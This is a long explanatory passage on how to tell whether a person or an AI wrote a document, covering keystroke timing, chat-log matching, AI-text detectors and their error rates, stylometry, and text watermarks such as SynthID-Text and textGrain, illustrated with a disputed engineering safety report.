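*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) compares where people pause when composing and when copying. Writers composing text tend to slow down before an unexpected word or a complicated phrase, whereas the speed of people copying depends mostly on how fast they can type. Condrey, whose company works on authorship verification, puts the correlation between difficulty and delay at 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying, where 0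 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Tests on logs from 4,971 writers suggest that a model using seven timing measures, given one genuine session and one copied or faked session, would rank the genuine one higher 83 per cent of the time. That result is useful for research but too weak to decide an individual case.

Timing shows that a person typed the words, not that the person thought of them.

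### Detecting wholesale pasting

People who give a chatbot a whole assignment often just paste in the answer. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested whether the pattern of a session reveals this when nothing in the log labels the AI's text. They used 1,447 sessions in which 63 paid writers composed stories and essays and could ask GPT-3, an older model, for short suggestions. The original logs recorded whether each insertion came from the writer or the model, so the researchers could check their results. Writers accepted at least three AI insertions in 1,253 sessions. The other 194 sessions, which had little or no AI text, were the comparison group. The study also covered 219 traces of real programming work.

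No public dataset shows people pasting in an entire AI text and lightly editing it, so Davalos and Zhang simulated it. Each of their 400 artificial writing sessions began with one to three pastes that made up 90 to 98 per cent of the document. After pauses long enough for reading, the simulated writer changed 3 to 12 per cent of the characters at a pace copied from a real writer.

In the real sessions, about 93 per cent of the characters that GPT-3 inserted remained in the final text. By contrast, only 14 per cent of the code suggestions that programmers accepted survived intact, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. If a log shows that a writer accepted an AI sentence, a reasonable first guess is therefore that most of it is still there. This guess is safer for short suggestions, which the writers in this study picked one at a time, than for a long draft.

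The researchers then trained a model on eight features, including the largest burst, the longest run of text without a two-second pause. It detected nearly all the simulated delegation and misclassified one of the 1,447 real writing sessions as delegation. A simple rule that flagged any session with a burst of more than 511 characters caught 97 per cent of the simulated cases, but wrongly flagged about 25 of the real sessions (1.7 per cent). Some of those may have been just fluent typing, since 511 characters take about a minute at the speeds typical of the study.

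The researchers simulated the delegation, so the results show how well the model recognises behaviour they specified, and real people may behave differently. When the simulation pasted text in smaller chunks, the model detected 82.5 per cent of cases, and Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that steady retyping would evade it altogether. False alarms may also be more common in ordinary life, because students and engineers routinely bring in text from other programs, which the paid writers had little reason to do.

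Timing patterns did not reliably distinguish ordinary collaboration with AI from work with little or no AI. The median largest burst was longer in the comparison group, at 242 characters against 167. Davalos and Zhang welcome this, because students who use AI as their course allows should not come under suspicion. But it also means the patterns are little help in enforcing a complete ban on AI or showing who composed a particular paragraph.

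### A timeline for the safety report

Suppose the engineer's word processor kept a keystroke log, and that the engineer pasted in the chatbot's third version one section at a time. The log for the section on the load limit might look like this:

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 15:40 | Typing: a 16-character heading |
| 15:41 | Paste: 1,400 characters at once |
| 15:41–15:47 | None |
| 15:47–15:58 | Nine small edits: 46 characters deleted, 71 typed |
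| 5 March, 09:20 | Deletion: the word "approximately" before "four tonnes" |

The paste is nearly three times the 511-character threshold, and the edits on 3 March amount to about 8 per cent of its length, so the section closely resembles the simulated delegation. The deletion on 5 March is small, but it may be the engineer's best evidence, because it suggests that the engineer read the crucial sentence closely enough to remove a hedge. That bears on whether the engineer adopted the four-tonne limit.

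The log doesn't show where the 1,400 characters came from. Davalos and Zhang warn that drafting in another program, dictation, templates and offline work can all resemble delegation. Whichever of these happened should have left a record the engineer can look for.

| Possible source of the paste | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| A draft in another program | That program's versions, showing the text growing before 15:41 |
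| Dictation | The recording, or the dictation app's history |
| The firm's template or an old report | The earlier file, containing the same sentences |
| Offline work that the software uploaded in one go | Copies saved on the laptop, and the syncing log |
| A chatbot | The chat export, with a matching reply from before 15:41 |

More than one explanation may be true. The engineer could have copied the section from ChatGPT into a notes app and drafted it there, or read a chatbot's answer aloud into a phone. Investigators should therefore trace the passage back until they find a record of either a person building it up or a chatbot producing it. A missing record doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the passage, because many dictation apps keep no audio. The search is short in this case because the chat export contains the same 1,400 characters in a reply from 15:38.

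### Matching prompts and notes to versions

An investigator can compare the chat log with the document's versions to find where each important statement first appeared. Suppose the engineer's site notebook gives a limit of four tonnes, the first prompt repeats it, and the chatbot's reply puts it into a sentence. The wording then came from the chatbot and the limit from the engineer. If the number had first appeared in the chatbot's reply, the engineer would need other evidence, such as a calculation, to show that it was more than the chatbot's guess.

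Successive prompts can also show how a person directed the AI. Suppose the first reply doesn't mention that a brace is missing on the platform's east side, the engineer points this out in the next prompt, and the third version mentions it. The prompt shows that the engineer noticed the missing brace, which no pattern of pauses in typing could show.

Such a match is stronger evidence than timing because it connects the content of separate records, often held in different places. To fake the whole sequence, the engineer would have to make the notebook, the provider's copy of the chat and the word processor's versions agree in wording and time. Matching also works for ordinary collaboration, where timing patterns fail. It is weaker when the notes have no reliable date, or when the writer worked mentally without leaving notes.

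### Second-language writers and other groups

People tend to pause more often and type in shorter bursts when writing in a second language than in their first. How this affects a keystroke test depends on what the test is designed to detect. Extra pauses could make copying look like composing, as Condrey warns, but long pauses were also part of the pattern in the simulated delegation. A student who drafts an essay in Spanish and pastes in an English translation might produce both the large paste and the pauses, even if every idea is their own.

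There is little direct evidence on whether these tests wrongly accuse second-language writers more often. Tian and colleagues compared 200 first-language and 200 second-language writers and found no significant difference in how keystroke measures related to essay quality, but this doesn't measure false accusations. Their study suggests that fluent writers might also look suspicious, because better essays went with shorter pauses and a smaller share of deletions, two traits that Crossley and colleagues found in copyists. However, better writers also made more insertions, which copyists rarely do.

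Davalos and Zhang cite Roh and colleagues as evidence of differences between first- and second-language writers, but that study did not compare the two groups. They are still right to recommend that institutions measure such a test's false-positive rate separately for each group before using it. Condrey cites a study of large-scale writing assessments that found negligible differences in fairness between demographic groups, but adds that motor impairments, screen readers and dictation can disrupt keystroke timing. Comparing writers with their own earlier sessions would help, though someone who dictates may have no keystrokes to compare.

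### The privacy objection

Process records can reveal much that a finished document doesn't, including abandoned sentences, embarrassing prompts and a typing rhythm distinctive enough to help identify the writer. In the user study by Zhu and colleagues, some writers valued having evidence to share but felt uneasy about detailed recording. Roh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which keystroke logging in a programming course reduced students' self-reported temptation to plagiarise but made some of them anxious.

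One way to protect the writer's privacy is to collect less data. Davalos and Zhang note that their features don't require a record of the words, and that snapshots up to 45 seconds apart were enough for programming work. Condrey proposes recording only the timing of keystrokes, rounded to five milliseconds. The rounding should blur the details that identify a typist while preserving long pauses, though this privacy benefit is projected and hasn't been measured. However, a writer can't use a log without words to show that an idea came from their notes.

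Another reply is to give the writer control. Grammarly keeps tracking data on the user's device until the user asks for a report. Davalos and Zhang want students to know in advance what the software logs and to see the same timeline as their teachers. In their view, a suspicious pattern can be a reason to talk with the student but never a finding of misconduct.

Control means little if students who refuse logging have no other way to answer an accusation, so Condrey argues that they should be able to defend their work orally instead, without a grade penalty for refusing.

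## Testing the finished text with detectors and style comparison

When a writer kept no drafts or refused logging, the finished text may be all there is to examine. A detector is a program that estimates from that text alone whether AI wrote it. A forensic linguist can instead compare the text with other writing by its supposed author. Both methods rely on the wording, so they mainly provide evidence about how the text was composed. Neither can show when the safety report was written or who changed the four to a five.

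### How detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Early detectors ran a finished text through such a model and measured how well the model predicted each word. The usual measure, perplexity, is low when the words are predictable. Low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text, but human writing that relies on standard phrases also scores low.

Later detectors use the same probabilities in subtler ways. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes two of them. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models, and Fast-DetectGPT scores many slightly altered versions of the text.

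Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of texts of known origin. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies through the text. Whatever the method, the detector gives the text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text.

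### The limit on every detector

No detector can separate human from AI writing better than the two actually differ. Schnell imagines two lotteries over all possible texts. The human lottery gives each text *x* a probability *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), and the AI lottery gives it *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*). The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |*P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) − *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)|

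The distance is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two lotteries give to any one set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are such a set. AI's probability of landing in it is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of AI texts that the detector catches. The human probability is the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Therefore:

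TPR − FPR ≤ TV

Suppose that all texts fall into three kinds, and that nothing within a kind distinguishes human writing from AI writing:

| Kind of text | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky | 60% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 20% |
| Smooth | 10% | 70% |

The differences are 50, 10 and 60 points, and half their sum is 60, so the distance is 0.6. A detector that flags every smooth text catches 70 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of human ones, and this 60-point gap is the largest possible under the formula. If a university will tolerate only 1 per cent false positives, the detector can catch at most 61 per cent of AI texts, but the real figure can be far lower. In this example, the detector could flag only one smooth text in ten to stay within the 1 per cent limit, and would catch 7 per cent of AI texts.

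Nobody knows the distance for real writing, and it varies because lawyers and schoolchildren write differently, as do different models given different prompts. But a good test result gives a rough minimum for the texts in that test. If a detector catches 90 per cent of the AI texts with almost no false positives, the distance must be about 0.9 or more. A longer text can only help the best possible detector, while paraphrasing can reduce the distance. A watermark, a pattern that a provider plants in its model's word choices, is meant to increase it.

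### What a flag means

Even a good detector's flag can't be interpreted without a base rate, the share of texts in the relevant group that are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. Here is what happens to 10,000 texts in two different groups:

| | 20% AI-written | 2% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 1,800 of 2,000 | 180 of 200 |
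| Human texts flagged | 80 of 8,000 | 98 of 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 65% |

A likelihood ratio separates the detector's contribution from that of the base rate. It is the number of times more probable a finding is on one account of the facts than on the rival account. Here a flag is 90 times more probable if AI wrote the text than if a person did (90 per cent divided by 1 per cent). Multiplying the odds before the test by 90 gives the odds after it. In the first group, the odds that AI wrote the text rise from 1:4 to 90:4, which is the 96 per cent in the table. In the second, they rise from 1:49 to 90:49, or 65 per cent.

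A panel that hears "1 per cent false positives" may conclude that it can be 99 per cent certain of guilt. This mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the chance that an innocent student will be flagged with the chance that a flagged student is innocent. In the second group, a flagged student has a 35 per cent chance of being innocent. In the extreme case of an essay that provably dates from 2015, a flag is wrong however low the detector's false-positive rate.

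A detector's percentage needs the same caution. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" could be a probability, a rescaled score, a ranking against other texts or the share of sentences that look like AI. The accuser should find out which it is before quoting the figure.

False alarms also accumulate when one person submits several texts. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on real applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays. In the three years before ChatGPT could have been used, GPTZero labelled 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of essays as AI-written with high confidence, but 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of applicants had at least one essay labelled this way.

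A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because multiplying two likelihood ratios of 90 to get 8,100 is valid only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that scores from both Pangram and GPTZero rose with long words and academic vocabulary, so the same human text could mislead both. The two detectors also sometimes disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written, and GPTZero classed 108 as human.

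### Error rates in independent tests

The most favourable evidence comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with AI versions of similar content and length. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on work by 99 authors and on AI text, some of which imitated those authors from five sample passages. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models reduce human abstracts to key points and then turn those points back into abstracts.

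The first table gives the share of human texts that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in six genres (Jabarian and Imas) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Amazon reviews under 50 words (Jabarian and Imas) | 1.9% | 3.0% | Refused to score some short texts |
| 495 passages of about 500 words (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Application essays, "AI" label only (Isley and colleagues) | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |
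| The same essays, counting "mixed" as a flag | 1.4–2.8% | 1.0–1.6% | Not tested |
| 5,000 scientific abstracts (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 0.02% | Not tested | Not tested |

The second gives the share of AI texts that each detector missed.

| AI texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages by Claude Opus 4 (Jabarian and Imas) | 2% | 3% | 37% |
| Plain prompts (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
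| Imitations of a particular author (Epoch AI) | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations of scientific authors only (Epoch AI) | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| Rewritten abstracts (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model | Not tested | Not tested |

A detector with a zero in the first table may still make errors, as may Humanly, which made none on 17 human sessions. Epoch AI's 495 passages are too few to rule out a true error rate of about 0.6 per cent, or somewhat more because each author supplied five of them. Jabarian and Imas also report rates at thresholds they chose to suit the texts being tested. For Pangram, the best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and no university could have known these values in advance. The tables' figures for full-length passages use an ordinary threshold of 0.5 instead.

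The miss rate depends heavily on which model wrote the text. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, Pangram missed 6.5 per cent of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 but 79.8 per cent of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. A clean result was only about 1.25 times as likely for a human abstract as for a Muse-Glimmer rewrite, so it is nearly worthless as evidence of human authorship if the writer could plausibly have used that model.

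To find out why, they trained their own detectors. A detector trained only on a company's earlier models usually still caught more than 85 per cent of a new model's rewrites, but it caught only 26.6 per cent of GPT-5's and 3.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's. Those two models' vocabulary had changed most from their predecessors'. A detector's accuracy can therefore fall sharply when a company releases a single new model. Pangram retired the version in this study on 30 September 2026, so the study's results, including the excellent false-positive rate, describe a program that customers no longer use.

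Running many detectors and acting on any flag increases the risk of a false accusation. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, each with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and the combination wrongly flagged 11.9 per cent of human abstracts. An accuser who tries several detectors and reports only the most damaging result creates the same risk, so here too a panel should ask how many were tried.

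Small differences in the submitted text can also change the result. When Isley and colleagues removed headings, essay questions and formatting marks before their analysis, the labels on 1,015 essays changed, 865 of them from AI to something else. An examiner should therefore test only the disputed words.

### Second-language writers and other groups

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of them, compared with 5.1 per cent of essays by American eighth-graders. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the same essays through a newer commercial detector, Plagramme. It flagged 23.1 per cent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, which is a large improvement but still a serious bias. In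 Czech, however, they found no consistent disadvantage for non-native writers.

Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who took an English test, more often than other applicants. This result is more relevant to a university that uses GPTZero today, because the essays were real and the detector was current. It doesn't show that other detectors are free of this bias.

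Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free research detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. The false-positive rates, meaning the share of these manuscripts wrongly flagged as AI-written, ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. When professional human editors had corrected the manuscripts, the rate rose from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT but fell from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent for MAGE. Human editing can therefore make an honest author look more or less suspicious, depending on the detector.

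The evidence for other groups is thinner. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector flagged 1.9 per cent of Reddit posts by probable autistic writers and 1.5 per cent of others. But the detector dates from 2019, and the researchers inferred which writers were autistic from the forum where they posted. They also report that Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, claims its false-positive rate differs by language background only for texts under 300 words.

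### Polished, translated and rewritten text

Most of these tests compare AI text with unaided human text, but many disputes concern text that is partly human and partly AI. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts and also write new abstracts from the full articles. For the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the versions with improved prose, and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent. Of the abstracts Gemini wrote from the articles, Pangram flagged 97 per cent and GPTZero 84 per cent.

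A flag from Pangram was overwhelming evidence against unaided writing, but it was only about 1.5 times as likely for an abstract that AI had written from scratch as for one that AI had polished. For GPTZero, the ratio was about 2.2. If a student admits to permitted polishing and denies anything more, a flag is therefore very little evidence against the denial. Gemini's instructions allowed more than grammar correction, so lighter help might trigger fewer flags.

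Other tests of polishing had similar results. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) summarises a study of letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors classed 97 to 100 per cent of the original letters as human, but flagged 75 to 85 per cent after ChatGPT had polished them, though only 15 to 25 per cent with high confidence. The effect can also depend on which model does the polishing. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai's accuracy at the lightest polishing setting was 23 per cent when GPT-4o polished the text and 90 per cent when Claude 4 Sonnet did.

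The senses of authorship are even more distinct in translation. When a chatbot translates a student's Spanish essay, it produces every English word, so a detector that flags the translation as AI-generated would be correct about the wording but misleading about the student's work.

Detectors can miss an AI draft that someone has disguised, so a person who openly polishes their own work with AI can face more suspicion than one who sets out to deceive. When Karr and colleagues put the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4 per cent of them. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely resistant to a different program, StealthGPT, so evasion depends on the tool. Rewriting by hand might have a similar effect, but neither study measured how much rewriting that would take.

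Some detectors now have a category between human and AI. Pangram separates fully human, AI-assisted and fully AI-generated text, and GPTZero has a "mixed" label. These labels are an improvement because they allow for a document like the safety report, in which the chatbot wrote 900 words and the engineer 300. But they have higher false-positive rates, as the application essays showed, and they don't show precisely how a document was written. Isley and colleagues explain that GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human text that AI has rewritten. Karr and colleagues conclude that scores can't be used to reconstruct the edits or measure how much of the thinking was the author's.

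### Comparing a text with a person's known writing

Forensic comparison assumes that each person has an idiolect, a fairly stable set of language habits. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, explains that the evidence is usually a combination of habits that are each common. For example, twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked an anonymous manifesto to other writings by Ted Kaczynski, the American serial bomber.

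Statistical methods count features that writers seldom think about. One widely used measure, Burrows's Delta, compares the frequencies of very common words. For example, "which" might make up 0.5 per cent of the words in a reference collection of inspection reports, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If it makes up 0.9 per cent of the disputed report, that is two standard deviations above average. If it makes up 0.7 per cent of the engineer's earlier reports, that is one standard deviation above, so the difference is 1. The examiner repeats this for many common words and averages the differences. A small average means the two styles are close.

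Similar style proves little until someone has measured how often different people write that much alike. To validate the method, an examiner should test it on texts of certain authorship that resemble the disputed one in genre, length and language, without being told who wrote them. The rates of false matches and false exclusions then give a likelihood ratio, as they do for a detector. US federal judges applying the *Daubert* test for expert evidence consider a method's known or potential error rate. The need for this check is clear from CUSUM, the charting method that misled courts in the 1990s.

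A method that works well in one setting may not work as well in another. Mikros cites a study in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and the method identified them much more accurately from their English texts. In another study, a language model chose among ten possible authors of film reviews and blog posts, and was right about 85 per cent of the time. A disciplinary panel faces a harder problem, because the real author may not be on its list of candidates.

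AI drafting makes a mismatch in style harder to interpret. Chatbots tend to standardise grammar and remove the quirks that identify a writer, so an essay a student polished with a chatbot may not resemble the student's earlier work, even if the chatbot changed none of the ideas. The mismatch then shows that something changed the wording, and the student may freely admit that.

A match is also weaker evidence, because a chatbot can imitate a person's style from samples. Studies that Mikros reviews found that imitations by models from 2024 and 2025 could usually be told apart from the real author's writing, and that models given only limited prompts struggled to reproduce the finer habits of ordinary writers. One of the studies also found that newer models write more like humans than older ones do, so these results may already be out of date. If the engineer used the same chatbot to draft the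 earlier reports that serve as comparison texts, a match might reflect the chatbot's style, and another engineer who used it might match equally well. The safest samples were written before ChatGPT's release or under supervision.

In the warehouse case, the engineer's own 300 words are probably too few and too scattered for a reliable comparison. A linguist could still look for places where the style changes, such as a rough paragraph in an otherwise smooth report. Investigators could then check those places in the version history, though a change in style might only mean that the engineer was tired.

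### A reason to inquire, but not proof

There is a strong case for taking a detector's flag seriously. Pangram flagged one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the true rate for such texts is no more than about 0.11 per cent. Pangram also caught 20 per cent of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the model whose rewrites it missed most often. A flag was therefore at least 180 times as likely for an AI rewrite as for an unaided abstract. People do much worse by eye. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge essays. If GPTZero's labels are correct, the officers' ratings would have ranked an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one about 70 per cent of the time. A university that ignored detectors would still suspect students, but on weaker evidence.

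The 96 per cent in the earlier example assumes that every text is either AI-written or wholly unaided, so it may not be enough for a panel to find misconduct, even on the balance of probabilities. Suppose the university allows AI polishing, and half of the 8,000 honest students use it. If the detector flags 64 per cent of polished essays, as Pangram did with the older abstracts, it flags 2,560 of those students, plus 40 of the 4,000 who wrote unaided. It still catches 1,800 AI-written essays, but only 41 per cent of its flags now correctly identify misconduct, even though it is no less sensitive to AI wording.

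The panel seldom knows how many students polish their essays, or how well the current version of the detector performs on polished essays. The student can't find out how a commercial program reached its result, which matters in cases such as *Newby v. Adelphi*, a New York student's challenge to a university's finding of AI use. The university can usually get better evidence by questioning the student. Schnell observes that a detector can analyze only the finished text, whereas an instructor can ask why the student chose an example, or how the argument would change under a new assumption, and choose the next question based on the answer.

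## Testing for a watermark

A provider can watermark text by building a pattern into its model's word choices. A program needs a secret key, kept by the provider, to find the pattern later. Ordinary detectors check whether a text resembles AI writing, so they can mistake human writing for it. A watermark test looks for a pattern that human writing should match only by chance, and an examiner can often calculate the probability of such a match.

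### The green-list method

In 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that is fairly easy to follow. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each time it is about to choose one, the watermarking program steps in:

1. It feeds the secret key and the previous token into a formula that splits the whole vocabulary, as if at random, into a "green" list and a "red" list.
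2. It slightly raises the odds of every green token.
3. The model then picks a token in the usual way. If several would do, the pick is now more likely to be green. If only one makes sense, the model will usually pick it whatever its colour.

To test a text, an examiner with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. A person writing without the key can't know which words are green, so their text should contain roughly the proportion expected by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that proportion:

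z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens tested, *g* is the number that are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text would contain γT green tokens on average. The square root is the standard deviation, which is how far the count typically differs from that average by chance. A *z* of 4 means the count is four standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

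Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5), each word is one token, and the watermark makes 65 per cent of the model's words green.

| Text | Green words | Expected by chance | Standard deviation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unchanged | 130 | 100 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 50 words, unchanged | 32.5 on average | 25 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 200 words, 80 of them replaced | 118 on average | 100 | 7.1 | 2.5 |

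Only the first text passes a threshold of 4, which unmarked text would pass by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The second has the same share of green words but is too short to pass. In the third, 78 of the 120 surviving words are green, but only 40 of the 80 unmarked replacements are, which lowers the overall share to 59 per cent. A text needs about 180 words to reach the threshold if 65 per cent of them are green, and 400 if 60 per cent are.

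The real *z* for the third row would be slightly lower. Each green list depends on the previous token, so replacing one word also changes the list for the next. A variant called Unigram avoids this by using the same green list throughout.

The figure of one in 30,000 also assumes that each token is independent evidence. An inspection report may repeat "maximum permitted load" thirty times, and if those words happen to be green, a naive program will count the same coincidence thirty times. An examiner should ask whether the program counts each repeated phrase only once.

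### SynthID-Text and textGrain

The green-list method slightly distorts the model's choices because it favours some words over others at every step. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, is designed to avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. Claude uses a version of it, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word might be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which word is used, but with the watermark, the secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Over many sentences, each word still appears about as often as it would without the watermark.

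SynthID-Text chooses each word by a knockout tournament. The model draws several candidates for the next word using its usual probabilities, and each candidate gets a score computed from the key. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. Real systems use many rounds, but one round between two candidates is enough to show why the method works.

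Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60 per cent chance and "grey" 40 per cent, and the key scores each word 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two draws produce the same word 52 per cent of the time, and the average score is then 0.5. In the other 48 per cent, the draws produce different words. The winner then scores 0 only if both words do, so its average score is 0.75. Overall, the chosen word averages 0.62, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text, and a detector can find that difference by averaging over a long passage. "Overcast" still wins 60 per cent of the time, because both draws produce it 36 per cent of the time and it wins half of the 48 per cent in which they differ.

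If the model assigns all the probability to one next word, both draws produce that word, so the choice can't carry a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word can only be "Mathematica". Factual prose and computer code therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays, and a safety report full of measurements and standard wording might also be hard to test.

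OpenAI's system, textGrain, leaves some randomness in the model's choices, whereas in some earlier schemes the key fixed those choices so completely that the same prompt could produce the same reply every time. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that the basic design makes the watermark harder to detect. They considered a text of *n* tokens in which editing leaves a fraction of about *n*<sup>−p</sup> still marked and the model's uncertainty about each token is about *n*<sup>−q</sup>. Two older schemes remain detectable in long texts if 2*p* + *q* is below 1, but textGrain requires *p* + *q* to be below ½.

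If *q* is 0.2, for example, *p* must be below 0.3 for textGrain and below 0.4 for the others. For 10,000 tokens, those limits correspond to surviving fractions of about 6 per cent for textGrain and 2.5 per cent for the others. The theorem describes what happens as texts grow longer, so these figures are illustrations and not cut-offs for a real document. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy scheme that keeps the same amount of randomness yet remains detectable where textGrain does not, so the weakness comes from how textGrain is constructed.

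Detection also depends on the scoring method. *TextSeal2* (2026) compared several watermarks, including SynthID-Text and a reconstruction of textGrain, on answers of 100 tokens. All of them were easier to detect when the test gave more weight to words that had plausible alternatives. Two programs with the same key can therefore give different results for the same passage.

### How often the test fails

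OpenAI has published error rates for textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the test catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It catches 17 per cent when a quarter of the words have been changed.

Tamim and Khan (2026) give the harshest assessment in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*. They tested open-source versions of three watermarking methods against the *Daubert* criteria. For each method, they generated 30 watermarked texts, then had a small language model paraphrase them.

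| | Green list | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts missed before any change | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Detections lost after rewording | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods can be tested and have passed peer review, but lack stable error rates and controlling standards and have only partial acceptance among experts.

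The experiment was small, and its design made detection likely to fail. The texts were only 50 tokens long, and the study used a threshold of 4 for the two green-list methods. With half the vocabulary green, a text needed at least 40 green tokens to pass, so a miss rate of 70 per cent or more is unsurprising. The models had 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial chatbot is likely to have. The 100 lost detections for the green-list method came from rewordings of nine texts, the only ones in which the detector had originally found the mark. All 24 of SynthID-Text's "misses" were verdicts of "uncertain", not "unmarked". The study did not test the system that Google runs.

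The 5.4 per cent false-positive rate is more worrying. One of the wrongly flagged texts was a standard sentence from typing tests. The paper describes the unmarked control texts both as human text and as paraphrased, so the rate for untouched human writing might differ. But if the 5.4 per cent false-positive rate and the 20 per cent detection rate held in practice, marked text would be less than four times as likely to be flagged as unmarked text. Moving the detector's threshold by 10 per cent in either direction changed 93.6 per cent of its verdicts. A party relying on any open-source version of SynthID-Text should have to show how that version performs on texts like the disputed one.

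In WaterPark, a larger 2025 study summarised by Tamim and Khan, Liang and colleagues tested ten methods on three models. SynthID-Text had a much higher detection rate on clean text in this study, at 99.8 per cent, but the rate fell to 49.8 per cent after moderate rewording and was 23.2 per cent after translation. Under stronger rewording, every method's detection rate fell below 30 per cent. Results also varied widely between models: under the same conditions, the green-list method caught 85.8 per cent of one model's texts and 33.4 per cent of another's. An expert therefore can't apply an error rate measured on one model to another.

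Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer who rewords the prosecution's text and shows the court that the new version no longer triggers the detector, making the evidence "evaporate". This would be a poor argument, because the disputed text still carries its watermark and nobody had claimed that a different text would. The demonstration does show that a *missing* watermark is weak evidence. The lawyer would do better to attack the detector's false-positive rate.

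### What a positive result proves

A strong positive result shows that a particular provider's system probably chose many of the words, but it doesn't show who typed the prompt. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies the user, the organisation or the chat, so linking the text to a person requires account records.

The result also doesn't show how much of the document the AI wrote. If the chatbot in the warehouse case had used the green-list watermark above, the report would contain an average of 735 green words, with 585 among the chatbot's 900 words and 150 among the engineer's 300. That gives a *z* of 7.8, far above the threshold. But a chatbot that wrote all 1,200 words with a slightly weaker watermark, making about 61 per cent of them green, would produce the same count.

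The sentence that states the load limit has only about 20 words. Even if the chatbot wrote all of them, the expected *z* for that sentence alone is 1.3. The test can show that a chatbot helped with the report, which the engineer might admit, but it can't show who wrote the sentence that matters most.

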